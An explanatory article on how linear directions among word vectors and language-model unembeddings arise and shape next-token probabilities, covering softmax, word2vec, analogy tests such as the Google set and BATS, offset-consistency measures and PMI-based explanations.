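# Linear directions of meaning in word and token embeddings, and how they shape what a language model says

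## How a language model turns vectors into word probabilities

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every item that could come next. It represents words as vectors, ordered lists of numbers that it learns by training on large amounts of text. Many differences in meaning correspond to roughly constant directions among the vectors. For example, the step from *king* to *queen* points in much the same direction as the step from *man* to *woman*. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported this pattern for word vectors in 2013. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) defined it precisely for the words that a large language model can output.

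The same vectors determine the probability of each next word. Their arrangement therefore affects what a model writes, and how the probabilities of other words change when training makes one word more or less likely. Both effects follow from elementary linear algebra in the last step of the model's computation.

### Tokens, dot products and projections

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words have their own token, and rarer words are split into several. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Llama 2, the Meta model that Park and colleagues studied, has about 32,000, and the later Llama 3.1 has 128,000, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Capital letters and a leading space make a different token, so "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" are three tokens with three vectors. Razin, Malladi and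 colleagues (2024) therefore count them separately in *Unintentional Unalignment* when they track which answers gain probability during training.

The dot product of two vectors, ⟨a, b⟩, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 1) it is 2·1 + 1·1 = 3. It also has a geometric reading:

⟨a, b⟩ = |a| |b| cos θ

Here |a| is the length of a (the square root of ⟨a, a⟩), and θ is the angle between the two vectors. The dot product is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero when they are orthogonal (at right angles).

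Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives cos θ, the cosine similarity, which runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with three words, each described by how often *pie*, *data* and *computer* occur near it in Wikipedia. *Cherry* has the vector (442, 8, 2), *digital* (5, 1683, 1670) and *information* (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine between *digital* and *information* is 0.996, and between *cherry* and *information* 0.018. Without the division, frequent words would look similar to everything, because their higher counts make their vectors longer. A language model's output layer uses the undivided dot product, so both the length and direction of a vector matter there.

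The projection of a onto b, (⟨a, b⟩ / ⟨b, b⟩) b, is the part of a that lies along b. In the example above, it is (1.5, 1.5). Subtracting it from a leaves (0.5, −0.5), which is orthogonal to b. Any vector splits this way into a part along a chosen direction and a part at right angles to it.

### Fixed vectors and the hidden state

In 2013, a word embedding meant a single vector for each word. Word2vec, for example, produces one vector for *chicken*, whether the word appears in a recipe or a joke. It is trained to distinguish words that occurred near a target word from words drawn at random. If the target is *apricot*, a nearby word might be *jam*. Training adjusts the vectors to make these guesses more accurate. Word2vec actually learns two vectors for each word, one for when it is the target and one for when it is a neighbor of another target, but users often discard the second set.

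A large language model also keeps two vectors for each token. It looks up the token's input embedding when the token occurs in the text so far, and uses the token's unembedding vector, written W_z for token z, to score it as a candidate for the next position. Training adjusts both vectors, and after training they stay the same for every text.

Context enters through the hidden state, h. The transformer, the standard network design for large language models, starts from the input embedding of the latest token and passes it through a stack of layers (126 in the largest Llama 3.1). Each layer adds to this running vector, partly through "attention", which brings in information from earlier tokens and gives some more weight than others. Jurafsky and Martin use the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". A fixed vector for *it* could record little more than that the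 word is a pronoun for animals and things, but the running vector at that point can hold traces of both the chicken and the road, since the sentence might go on to say that the chicken was too tired or the road too wide. The last layer outputs h, which in this Llama model is a list of 16,384 numbers.

The literature is not consistent about names, and "embedding" in particular can mean almost any of these.

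| Vector | Belongs to | Depends on context? | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | a word in a model such as word2vec | no | static embedding |
| Input embedding | a token in the text so far | no | token embedding |
| Unembedding, W_z | a token that could come next | no | output embedding; γ in Park and colleagues |
| Hidden state, h | the whole preceding text | yes | embedding, or λ, in Park and colleagues; hidden embedding in Razin and colleagues |

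### One matrix or two

Stacking the input embeddings as rows gives a matrix of the same shape as stacking the unembeddings does, so a model can use a single matrix for both. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended this for the recurrent networks of the time, calling it weight tying. On the Penn Treebank, a common test corpus, sharing the matrix cut one model from 66 million to 51 million parameters and lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 78.4 to 74.3.

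Jurafsky and Martin describe sharing one matrix as the more common arrangement, but this is truer of small models than of large ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters share the matrix, while those of 8 billion or more use two. It also lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 among the models with two matrices, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as models with one. Sharing saves a larger fraction of the parameters in small models. In the Pythia family, the two matrices hold over 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter model and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

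When a model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the two differ considerably. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's input embedding with its unembedding in several such models and found the two largely orthogonal. This is weak evidence on its own, because unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and two sets of vectors could have the same internal arrangement but be rotated relative to each other. Lopardo and colleagues tested for such a rotation in a version of OLMo-1B with separate matrices. The average cosine between a token's two vectors was 0.012 before alignment, 0.440 after the best possible rotation of one set onto the other, and 0.574 after the best linear map. The two arrangements therefore overlap, but they differ by more than a rotation.

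A matrix shared between the input embeddings and the unembeddings ends up more like an unembedding matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared two OLMo-1B runs, one with a shared matrix and one with separate matrices. After alignment, the shared matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.719 with the unembeddings and 0.525 with the input embeddings. The runs used different versions of the training data, which slightly weakens the comparison, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering. Press and Wolf had already found part of the reason. In the networks they analyzed, a training step at one position changes the input embedding of only the current word but the unembedding of every word in the vocabulary.

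Press and Wolf also compared how similar pairs of words are in a model's two sets of vectors. The rank correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.77 for word2vec, and 0.13 and 0.16 for their two language models with separate matrices. A regularity among word2vec's vectors, or among a language model's input embeddings, may therefore not hold among the unembeddings, which set the output.

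### From scores to probabilities

The score of token z, its logit, is the dot product ⟨W_z, h⟩. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function with the name softmax converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one, which makes it positive, and dividing by the total, which makes them sum to 1:

P(z | x) = exp⟨W_z, h⟩ / Σ_z′ exp⟨W_z′, h⟩

Here x is the preceding text, from which the model computed h, and the sum runs over every token z′ in the vocabulary.

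Jurafsky and Martin, in a draft from January 2026, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for *all*, 0.9 for *the*, 0.1 for *your* and −0.5 for *that*. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, the program usually draws one token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Many systems first divide the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 favors the most likely tokens. At 0.5, the probability of *all* rises to 0.59 and the probability of *that* falls to 0.02.

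Because the probabilities must sum to 1, one token's probability can't change without changing at least one other. If the logit of *all* rises by 1 and the other three logits stay fixed, the probabilities become 0.68, 0.19, 0.08 and 0.05. The other three probabilities fall by the same proportion, so *the* is still about 2.2 times as likely as *your*.

That last observation holds in general. Dividing the probability of token a by that of token b cancels the sum they share, and taking the logarithm of the ratio gives their log-odds in one line:

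log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = ⟨W_a, h⟩ − ⟨W_b, h⟩ = ⟨W_a − W_b, h⟩

Log-odds of 0 mean that tokens a and b are equally likely, and log-odds of 1 mean that a is about 2.7 times as likely as b. For a given hidden state h, the log-odds depend on the two tokens only through the difference W_a − W_b. The further h extends in the direction of that difference, the more likely a is relative to b. The part of h orthogonal to the difference has no effect on their relative probability.

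The position of a single unembedding has no meaning by itself. Park and colleagues note that adding the same vector to every unembedding would shift every logit by the same amount, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. The differences between unembeddings would also stay the same.

Suppose a model has only two tokens, with vectors W_king = (2, −1) and W_queen = (2, 1), and the preceding text produces h = (1, 0.5). The logit of *king* is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and that of *queen* is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, which gives *king* a probability of 0.27 and *queen* 0.73. The log-odds of *queen* over *king* are 1, which is also the dot product of h with the difference W_queen − W_king = (0, 2). Changing the first entry of h from 1 to 3 raises both logits by 4 but leaves the probabilities the same, because the first entry of the difference is zero. Changing the second entry from 0.5 to −0.5 instead makes the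 log-odds −1, so the two probabilities swap.

### Meaning in the differences, and side effects of training

In this toy case, the first entry might stand for royalty and the second for gender. In real models, individual coordinates generally have no clear interpretation, and a gender direction, if there is one, probably involves a great many of them. The toy case also assumes that *queen* and *king* differ only in gender, but in a real vocabulary the difference between their vectors could just as well be peculiar to those two words. The first thing to test is therefore whether such differences carry meaning consistently, so that the same direction separates *woman* from *man*, *actress* from *actor*, and similar pairs throughout the vocabulary.

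Training that makes one token more likely can also change the relative probabilities of other tokens. Suppose the toy vocabulary also has *woman* at (0, 1) and *man* at (0, −1), and training favors *queen* over *king* by moving h from (1, 0.5) to (1, 1.5). The log-odds of *queen* over *king* rise from 1 to 3, and so do those of *woman* over *man*, although neither word was in the training. This happens because *woman* differs from *man* in the same direction as *queen* differs from *king*. It can't be explained by tokens competing for a fixed total of probability, since that competition scales all the other tokens by the same factor. In real models, the side effect can work against the purpose of the training. Razin and colleagues found that training a model to answer *No* rather than *Never* can sharply raise the probability of *Yes*.

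## Word analogies and constant offsets between vectors

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, looked for such consistent directions with word analogies. Each question has the form "a is to b as c is to ?", for example "man is to woman as king is to ?". The offset method applies the step from a to b to the third word. It computes

y = b − a + c

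from the three words' vectors, and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to y. In the toy vocabulary above, *man* is at (0, −1), *woman* at (0, 1) and *king* at (2, −1). That gives y = (0, 1) − (0, −1) + (2, −1) = (2, 1), which is exactly the vector of *queen*. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions and y almost never lands on a word, so the method takes the nearest one.

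Their vectors came from a recurrent neural network, a language model that processes text one word at a time and updates its hidden state after each. It was trained on 320 million words of broadcast news, not on analogies. The first test set contained analogy questions about grammatical forms of adjectives, nouns and verbs. Vectors of 640 numbers gave the right answer to 34.7% of the questions. Combining several networks into vectors of 1,600 numbers raised this to 39.6%, with 62.2% on verbs but only 23.9% on adjectives. Random guessing would score a small fraction of a percent. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique based on word counts, reached 16.5% at best on the same text. The second test set covered 69 relations of meaning, and the task was to rate how well a word pair fits a relation. The recurrent network's vectors did best there too.

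### How word2vec learns its vectors

A recurrent network of this kind took about eight weeks to train on a single processor. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, removed the network's hidden layer, which made training fast enough to use billions of words. Their software, word2vec, has two variants. Continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four after it, and predicts the missing word. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle. For each word, it picks a random number, up to 10 in their main experiments, and predicts that many words on either side, so training uses close neighbors more often than distant ones.

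Of word2vec's two vectors for each word w, let v_w be the one for w as the given word and u_w the one for w as a possible neighbor. In skip-gram's basic form, the probability of finding word o near word w is

P(o | w) = exp⟨u_o, v_w⟩ / Σ_x exp⟨u_x, v_w⟩

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the softmax of a language model's output layer, with v_w in place of the hidden state h and u_o in place of the unembedding W_o. Because v_w is fixed, unlike h, the model predicts the same neighbors for a word wherever it occurs.

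Computing that sum at every step is slow, because the vocabulary may hold anything from a hundred thousand to ten million words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, avoided it with negative sampling. For each pair (w, o) that occurs in the text, the program draws k random words n₁, …, n_k, and training increases the quantity

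log σ(⟨u_o, v_w⟩) + Σ_i log σ(−⟨u_nᵢ, v_w⟩)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term grows when the dot product of the observed pair rises, and the others grow when the dot products of the random pairs fall. (Many readers struggled with this formula. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, devoted a separate note to it because they found the original description "somewhat cryptic".)

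Differentiating the formula shows that one training step adds u_o to v_w, scaled in proportion to 1 − σ(⟨u_o, v_w⟩), and subtracts each u_nᵢ, scaled in proportion to σ(⟨u_nᵢ, v_w⟩). Suppose w is *apricot* and o is *jam*. If their dot product is 0, the factor is 0.5 and *apricot* moves noticeably towards *jam*. If the dot product is already 4, the factor is 0.02 and *apricot* barely moves. Two words that appear near the same words get similar pushes throughout training and end up with similar vectors. It is less obvious why the differences between vectors should also line up. The usual explanations use pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts.

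Two further settings deal with very common words. The program draws its random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 100 times as frequent as another comes up only about 32 times as often. It also skips many occurrences of common words in the text, because a model learns much less from seeing *France* near *the* than from seeing *France* near *Paris*. It skips each occurrence of a word with frequency f with probability 1 − √(t/f), where t is typically about 0.00001, so a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences.

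### The Google analogy test set

The first word2vec paper also introduced a larger test, now usually called the Google analogy test set. Of its 19,544 questions, 8,869 are semantic and cover five relations, such as capital and country (*Athens*, *Greece*) or country and currency (*Angola*, *kwanza*). The other 10,675 are syntactic and cover nine relations, such as singular and plural (*mouse*, *mice*). Mikolov and colleagues compiled lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions. For example, 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. Only the exact word counts as correct, so synonyms are marked wrong.

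They compared four kinds of model, all trained on the same text and using vectors of 640 numbers. The last column gives accuracy on the earlier set of grammatical questions by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig.

| Model | Semantic (%) | Syntactic (%) | Earlier grammatical set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9 | 36 | 35 |
| Feedforward network | 23 | 53 | 47 |
| CBOW | 24 | 64 | 61 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 | 56 |

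Their best result on the whole set was 65.6%, from skip-gram vectors of 1,000 numbers trained on 6 billion words of news. In the second paper, negative sampling with 15 random words per pair reached 61%, using vectors of 300 numbers trained on a billion words. With 5 random words per pair and some occurrences of common words removed, it reached 60% after 14 minutes of training.

Some of the mistakes are reasonable. The offset from *Japan* to *sushi* gave *bratwurst* for Germany and *pizza* for the USA, and the offset from *copper* to *Cu* gave *plutonium* for uranium. Mikolov and colleagues also found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. This suggests that a single offset is a noisy estimate of what the pairs have in common.

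Mikolov and colleagues argued that linear regularities are not limited to simple models like skip-gram, which scores words using only dot products. They noted that vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, also got much better at analogies with more training data.

### Passing the test without parallel offsets

When the program looks for the word nearest to y, it skips the three words in the question, such as *man*, *woman* and *king* in "man is to woman as king is to ?" This allows the test to succeed even when the offsets have nothing in common.

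Suppose *car* is at (5, 1), *cars* at (5, 2), *apple* at (1, 5), *apples* at (2, 5) and *house* at (4, 4). The offset from *car* to *cars* is (0, 1) and the one from *apple* to *apples* is (1, 0), so the two are at right angles. For "car is to cars as apple is to ?", y = (0, 1) + (1, 5) = (1, 6). The cosine similarity of y is 0.999 with *apple*, 0.977 with *apples*, 0.81 with *house* and lower still with *car* and *cars*. The nearest word is *apple*, but the rule excludes it, so the answer is *apples*, which the test counts as correct. The method finds the plural because *apples* lies close to *apple*. Subtracting the *car*-to-*cars* offset from *apple* instead of adding it gives (1, 4), and the nearest permitted word is still *apples*, at 0.991.

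Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how often this happens in real skip-gram vectors. Without the exclusion, the nearest word to y was c in 93% of the questions and b in another 5%. He then compared the offset method with simpler rules that keep the exclusion but use less information. On one set of vectors, the offset method answered 60% of the Google questions correctly. Returning the word nearest to b + c, which ignores a, answered 31% correctly, and returning the nearest neighbor of c, which ignores both a and b, answered 24%. For plurals, the nearest neighbor of c was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time.

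So the offset does contribute something on average, but how much depends on the vectors. Linzen's three sets of vectors differed only in how many neighboring words skip-gram had to predict. The set with the narrowest window, two words on each side, had the lowest accuracy (53%) but the largest lead over the simple rules (at least 41 points). Ranking the sets by accuracy alone would therefore put the one with the best evidence for consistent offsets last.

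Linzen also reversed the questions. If the offset from Chicago to Illinois works for other cities and states, the offset from Illinois to Chicago should work equally well, because it is the same apart from its sign. But reversing the questions lowered accuracy on cities and states from 69% to 17%. This is partly because two cities in one state can't have the same offset to it unless their vectors are identical. However, accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% on capitals and countries, which pair one to one. Across relations, the change in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in the nearest-neighbor rule's accuracy.

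Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that in two other sets of vectors, too, accuracy dropped as the correct answer was further from c. They also noted that the exclusion makes some questions impossible to answer correctly. The answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to ?" is *white*, which is excluded because it appears in the question.

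### How parallel the offsets would have to be

Rogers and colleagues suggested that the method tends to return c because the offset is too small to move it far. But Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that the offsets in word2vec are about as long as the word vectors themselves, and argued that the problem is instead the offsets' direction.

Suppose every word vector has length 1, and call the correct answer d. Then y is closer to d than to c when ⟨y, d⟩ is larger than ⟨y, c⟩. Substituting y = c + (b − a) and rearranging gives the condition

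⟨b − a, d − c⟩ > 1 − ⟨c, d⟩

The left side measures how well the two offsets agree, and the right side is the cosine distance between c and d. For vectors of length 1, the right side equals half the squared length of d − c. If the two offsets are also equally long, the condition is that the cosine between them exceeds 0.5, which means they point within 60 degrees of each other. In word2vec, Fournier and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.3 between offsets for grammatical relations, and a lower average for other kinds of relations. When they allowed the words in the question as answers, accuracy on grammatical relations fell from 69% to 10%.

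The usual test, with the exclusion, hides this in its scoring. The dot product of y with the correct answer splits into three parts:

⟨y, d⟩ = ⟨c, d⟩ + ⟨b − a, d − c⟩ + ⟨b − a, c⟩

The first part is the similarity of *apple* to *apples*, the second is the agreement between the offsets, and the third is the same for every candidate answer. Only the second is evidence of a constant direction. Fournier and colleagues found that the second part was almost always smaller than the first, though still positive on average for every relation they tried.

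### Accuracy on a wider range of relations

The Google set also flatters the method by its choice of questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, pointed out that two versions of the capital–country relation make up 57% of its semantic half. They built a more balanced replacement, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 99,200 questions. It has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations, ten relations in each of four groups:

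- inflection, such as *student* and *students*
- derivation, such as *able* and *unable*
- lexicographic relations, such as *sofa* and *couch* or *clean* and *dirty*
- encyclopedic relations, such as *Athens* and *Greece* or *dog* and *bark*

GloVe also learns word embeddings, by fitting vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. Its creators reported about 75% on the Google set. Gladkova and colleagues trained their own GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) cite this drop as a reason to tie any claim of linear structure to a particular model, test set and relation. The same caution applies to Llama 2, on which Park and colleagues tested similar word pairs.

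The averages conceal enormous variation. Gladkova and colleagues also tested vectors that they computed directly from word counts, with these results for a window of three words:

| Relation | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | *Athens*, *Greece* | 77 |
| Regular plural | *student*, *students* | 71 |
| Comparative | *strong*, *stronger* | 61 |
| Binary opposites | *up*, *down* | 33 |
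| Male and female | *actor*, *actress* | 25 |
| Exact synonyms | *sofa*, *couch* | 16 |
| Verb and person who does it | *provide*, *provider* | 2 |
| Animal and shelter | *fox*, *den* | 0 |

The relation behind the famous *king* and *queen* example is one of the weaker ones here. A typical wrong answer was another form of a word in the question, such as *potatoes* for "*cherry* is to *red* as *potato* is to what?"

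### Comparing true pairs with shuffled pairs

A better test would measure directly how well the offsets agree, but a high average cosine between them can also be misleading. Suppose all the country names lie in one region of the space and all the capitals in another. Then every offset from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the offset from *France* to *Beijing*. The average cosine would be high even if the vectors didn't encode which capital belongs to which country.

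Fournier and colleagues therefore used two scores. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation. The pairing consistency score compares these cosines with those found after shuffling the pairs so that each country has the wrong capital. It is the chance that a random cosine from the true pairs is higher than a random one from the shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means that the offsets of the true pairs are no more parallel than those of the shuffled pairs, and 1 means that every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one.

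They applied both to BATS. Besides word2vec and GloVe, they tested the input embeddings of two early transformers, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2.

| Group of relations | Concentration, word2vec | Concentration after shuffling, word2vec | Pairing, word2vec | Pairing, GloVe | Pairing, BERT | Pairing, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 0.821 | 0.651 |
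| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 0.710 | 0.632 | 0.732 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 0.623 | 0.569 | 0.513 |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.508 |

Offsets for grammatical inflection are far from parallel, but the true offsets agree much better than shuffled ones, both in word2vec and in BERT's input embeddings. Derivation does moderately well by the same comparison, and in GPT-2 it does better than inflection. For encyclopedic relations, most of the apparent agreement arises because each group of words occupies its own region of the space. In word2vec, shuffling lowers their average cosine only from 0.198 to 0.170, and offsets between two mismatched groups of encyclopedic words have an even higher average, 0.260. Synonyms, opposites and the other lexicographic relations show hardly any common direction.

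BATS includes male-female among its encyclopedic relations, so the average over the ten relations in that group doesn't show how male-female does on its own. A low analogy score doesn't always mean that the vectors lack the information. Fournier and colleagues also tested Numberbatch, whose vectors draw on a hand-built database of facts about words. Numberbatch had the highest pairing consistency of the six sets of vectors in every group of relations, but it did worse than word2vec on the ordinary analogy test in every group.

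### Separable words without parallel offsets

Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, tried to recover relations that the offset method misses. They blamed its errors partly on the peculiarities of single words. *Queen* is also a rock group, so its vector differs from that of *king* in ways unrelated to gender. Given the pair *lion* and *pride*, the method matched *bird* with *ambition* instead of *flock*. Averaging the offsets of many pairs helped somewhat, but a method without offsets helped more. It trains a classifier to recognize words of the target class, such as capitals, and multiplies the classifier's probability for each candidate by the candidate's similarity to the source word, such as *France*. On skip-gram vectors, this raised accuracy from 61% to 87% for inflection and from 11% to 46% for derivation. Accuracy on lexicographic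 relations stayed low, at 15%, perhaps because the synonyms of assorted words don't form a class.

A classifier of this sort separates the source words from the target words with a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in many dimensions. This linear separation is a weaker requirement than parallel offsets. Suppose three singular nouns have 0 as their first coordinate, their plurals have 1, and the offsets between them are (1, 3, 0), (1, 0, 3) and (1, −3, 0). The first two offsets are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.1, and the first and third point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8. But the plane where the first coordinate equals 0.5 still separates all the singulars from all the plurals, and the direction perpendicular to it, (1, 0, 0), is the component that every offset shares.

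Real word vectors seem to resemble this case. In *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020) examined 19 sets of published vectors with BATS. The average cosine between offsets ranged from 0.05 to 0.11. (Fournier and colleagues reported higher figures, perhaps partly because they kept only one correct answer per word.) For each relation, Kennedy and colleagues fitted the hyperplane with the widest margin between source and target words, and took the direction perpendicular to it. To answer a question, they moved a fixed distance from the source word along this direction and looked for the nearest words, without excluding any.

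The new direction gave better answers than the averaged offset in all 19 sets. On the Google News skip-gram vectors it scored 0.51, against 0.35 for the averaged offset and 0.20 for taking the nearest neighbors of the source word. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many correct answers a method finds with how highly it ranks them. Adding a classifier for the target class raised the new direction's score to 0.58.

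Separating two groups of words would prove little by itself, because in 300 dimensions a hyperplane can separate almost any 50 points from any other 50, whatever the words mean. Kennedy and colleagues got stronger evidence by fitting each hyperplane without the pair they were testing, so the direction had to work for new words. Even then, the direction only distinguishes classes, such as plurals from singulars or capitals from countries, and choosing *Paris* rather than *Beijing* still depends on starting from *France*.

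A shared part of this kind would be enough to shift the log-odds in a language model's output layer by the same amount for every pair. If the three offsets above were differences between unembeddings, moving h by one unit along (1, 0, 0) would raise the log-odds of every plural over its singular by exactly 1, even though the offsets are far from parallel. The remaining parts of the offsets would affect the change in log-odds only if h also moved in other directions.

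## Why training on text produces linear structure

Word2vec learns only from neighboring words. If its offsets from singular words to their plurals share a direction, the cause must be the statistics of those neighbors and how training turns them into vectors.

### What word2vec computes

The statistic that matters most is pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a word w and a possible neighbor o, it is

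PMI(w, o) = log [P(w, o) / (P(w) P(o))] = log [P(o | w) / P(o)]

Suppose a text yields a million word-neighbor pairs. *Apricot* is the word in 1,000 of them and *jam* is the neighbor in 2,000, so we would expect the two to occur together twice by chance. If they occur together 40 times, their PMI is log 20, or about 3.0. A PMI of 0 means two words occur together as often as expected by chance.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where skip-gram with negative sampling comes to rest. Let x be the dot product ⟨u_o, v_w⟩. Each time the pair occurs in the text, training pushes x up in proportion to 1 − σ(x). The k random words per pair also produce the combination of w and o by accident, about k times as often as chance alone would in the text, and each accident pushes x down in proportion to σ(x). If the pair occurs N times and chance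 predicts N₀, the pushes balance when

N (1 − σ(x)) = k N₀ σ(x)

Since σ(x) / (1 − σ(x)) = e^x, this gives e^x = N / (k N₀), and therefore

⟨u_o, v_w⟩ = PMI(w, o) − log k

With five random words per pair, the dot product for *apricot* and *jam* should settle at 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4. The values for all pairs form a table with a row for each word and a column for each neighbor. Training finds two much thinner tables, the word vectors and the neighbor vectors, whose dot products reproduce the large one. This is matrix factorization, and Levy and Goldberg call it implicit because word2vec never builds the large table.

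The result is exact only if every dot product can vary independently of the others, which requires roughly as many dimensions as words. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, but word vectors usually have only a few hundred dimensions. With too few dimensions, training fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. The result also can't be exact for a pair that never occurs, because its PMI is minus infinity and a dot product is finite.

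Karkada and colleagues proved a result in 2025 that covers smaller numbers of dimensions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) restates it. Models like word2vec approximate a table with the entries 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is the ratio P(w, o) / (P(w) P(o)) and its logarithm is the PMI. When r is 1.5, the entry is 0.40 and the PMI is 0.41. When r is 20, the entry is 1.8 and the PMI is 3.0. For a pair that never occurs, the entry is −2 and the PMI is minus infinity.

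A symmetric table like this is a sum of patterns, called eigenvectors. Each pattern assigns one number to every word, and its eigenvalue measures how much it contributes to the table. A model with 300 dimensions learns the 300 strongest patterns. A word's coordinate in each dimension is its number in that pattern, multiplied by the square root of the size of the eigenvalue. To explain constant offsets, we therefore have to explain why the strongest co-occurrence patterns follow properties like gender and number.

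### The ratio argument

The creators of GloVe suggested that *king* relates to *queen* as *man* relates to *woman* because, for every word χ in the vocabulary,

p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) ≈ p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman)

where p(χ | king) is the probability of finding χ near *king*. In the examples of Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, both ratios should be about 1 for *walks* or *food*, above 1 for *he* or *Henry*, and below 1 for *she*, *dress* or *Elizabeth*.

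Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved that this condition gives equal offsets if word2vec fits the PMI table exactly. The logarithm of the left-hand ratio is PMI(king, χ) − PMI(queen, χ), because P(χ) cancels. By Levy and Goldberg's result, this equals ⟨u_χ, v_king − v_queen⟩, since log k cancels too. The same holds for *man* and *woman*. If the two ratios are equal for every χ, then

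⟨u_χ, (v_king − v_queen) − (v_man − v_woman)⟩ = 0 for every χ

The vector in brackets is orthogonal to every neighbor vector. If the neighbor vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector has this property, so the two offsets are equal. Conversely, equal offsets imply equal ratios.

*Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) derives a looser version from a condition on co-occurrence with one free constant. The paper concludes that the four words form a parallelogram when the constant is 1, and otherwise a trapezoid, in which the offsets are mainly parallel but have different lengths.

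The ratio argument doesn't explain why the ratios should match, or why the pattern shows up despite errors. Real ratios match only roughly. Because of the rock group Queen, for example, *guitarist* probably occurs near *queen* more often than near *king*, with no matching difference between *woman* and *man*. The vectors also fit the PMI table only roughly. Arora and colleagues measured an average error of 17% in their own vectors, and the usual analogy calculation combines six dot products. The best answer often beats the next best by less than that error, so the errors could easily have hidden the pattern.

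### Random walks and averaging out the noise

Arora and colleagues addressed the errors with a model of how text is generated. A vector c represents the current topic and drifts slowly over a sphere. At each step, the probability of word w is proportional to exp⟨v_w, c⟩. This is a language model's softmax with c in place of the hidden state. Their main assumption is that the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, which makes the softmax's denominator nearly the same value, Z, for every topic.

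Two words that occur close together share almost the same c, so the probability of seeing both is the average of exp⟨v_w + v_w′, c⟩ / Z² over all topics. For a random direction c in d dimensions, the dot product follows roughly a bell curve with variance |v_w + v_w′|²/d, and the average of its exponential is exp(|v_w + v_w′|²/2d). A single word works the same way. Subtracting the logarithms leaves

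PMI(w, w′) ≈ ⟨v_w, v_w′⟩ / d

This holds even when the vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words. Having few dimensions also reduces the effect of noise. If the ratio condition holds only roughly, each word χ in the vocabulary gives one noisy equation for the offset between *king* and *queen*. With n words and d dimensions, there are n equations but only d unknowns, so much of the noise averages out. The relative error is multiplied by about √(d/n), which would be 0.07 for 300 dimensions and the 68,430 words in the paper's experiments.

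The averaging works only if the noise is unrelated to the main directions of the word vectors. The rock-group sense of *queen* probably violates this condition, because it affects all the musical words together.

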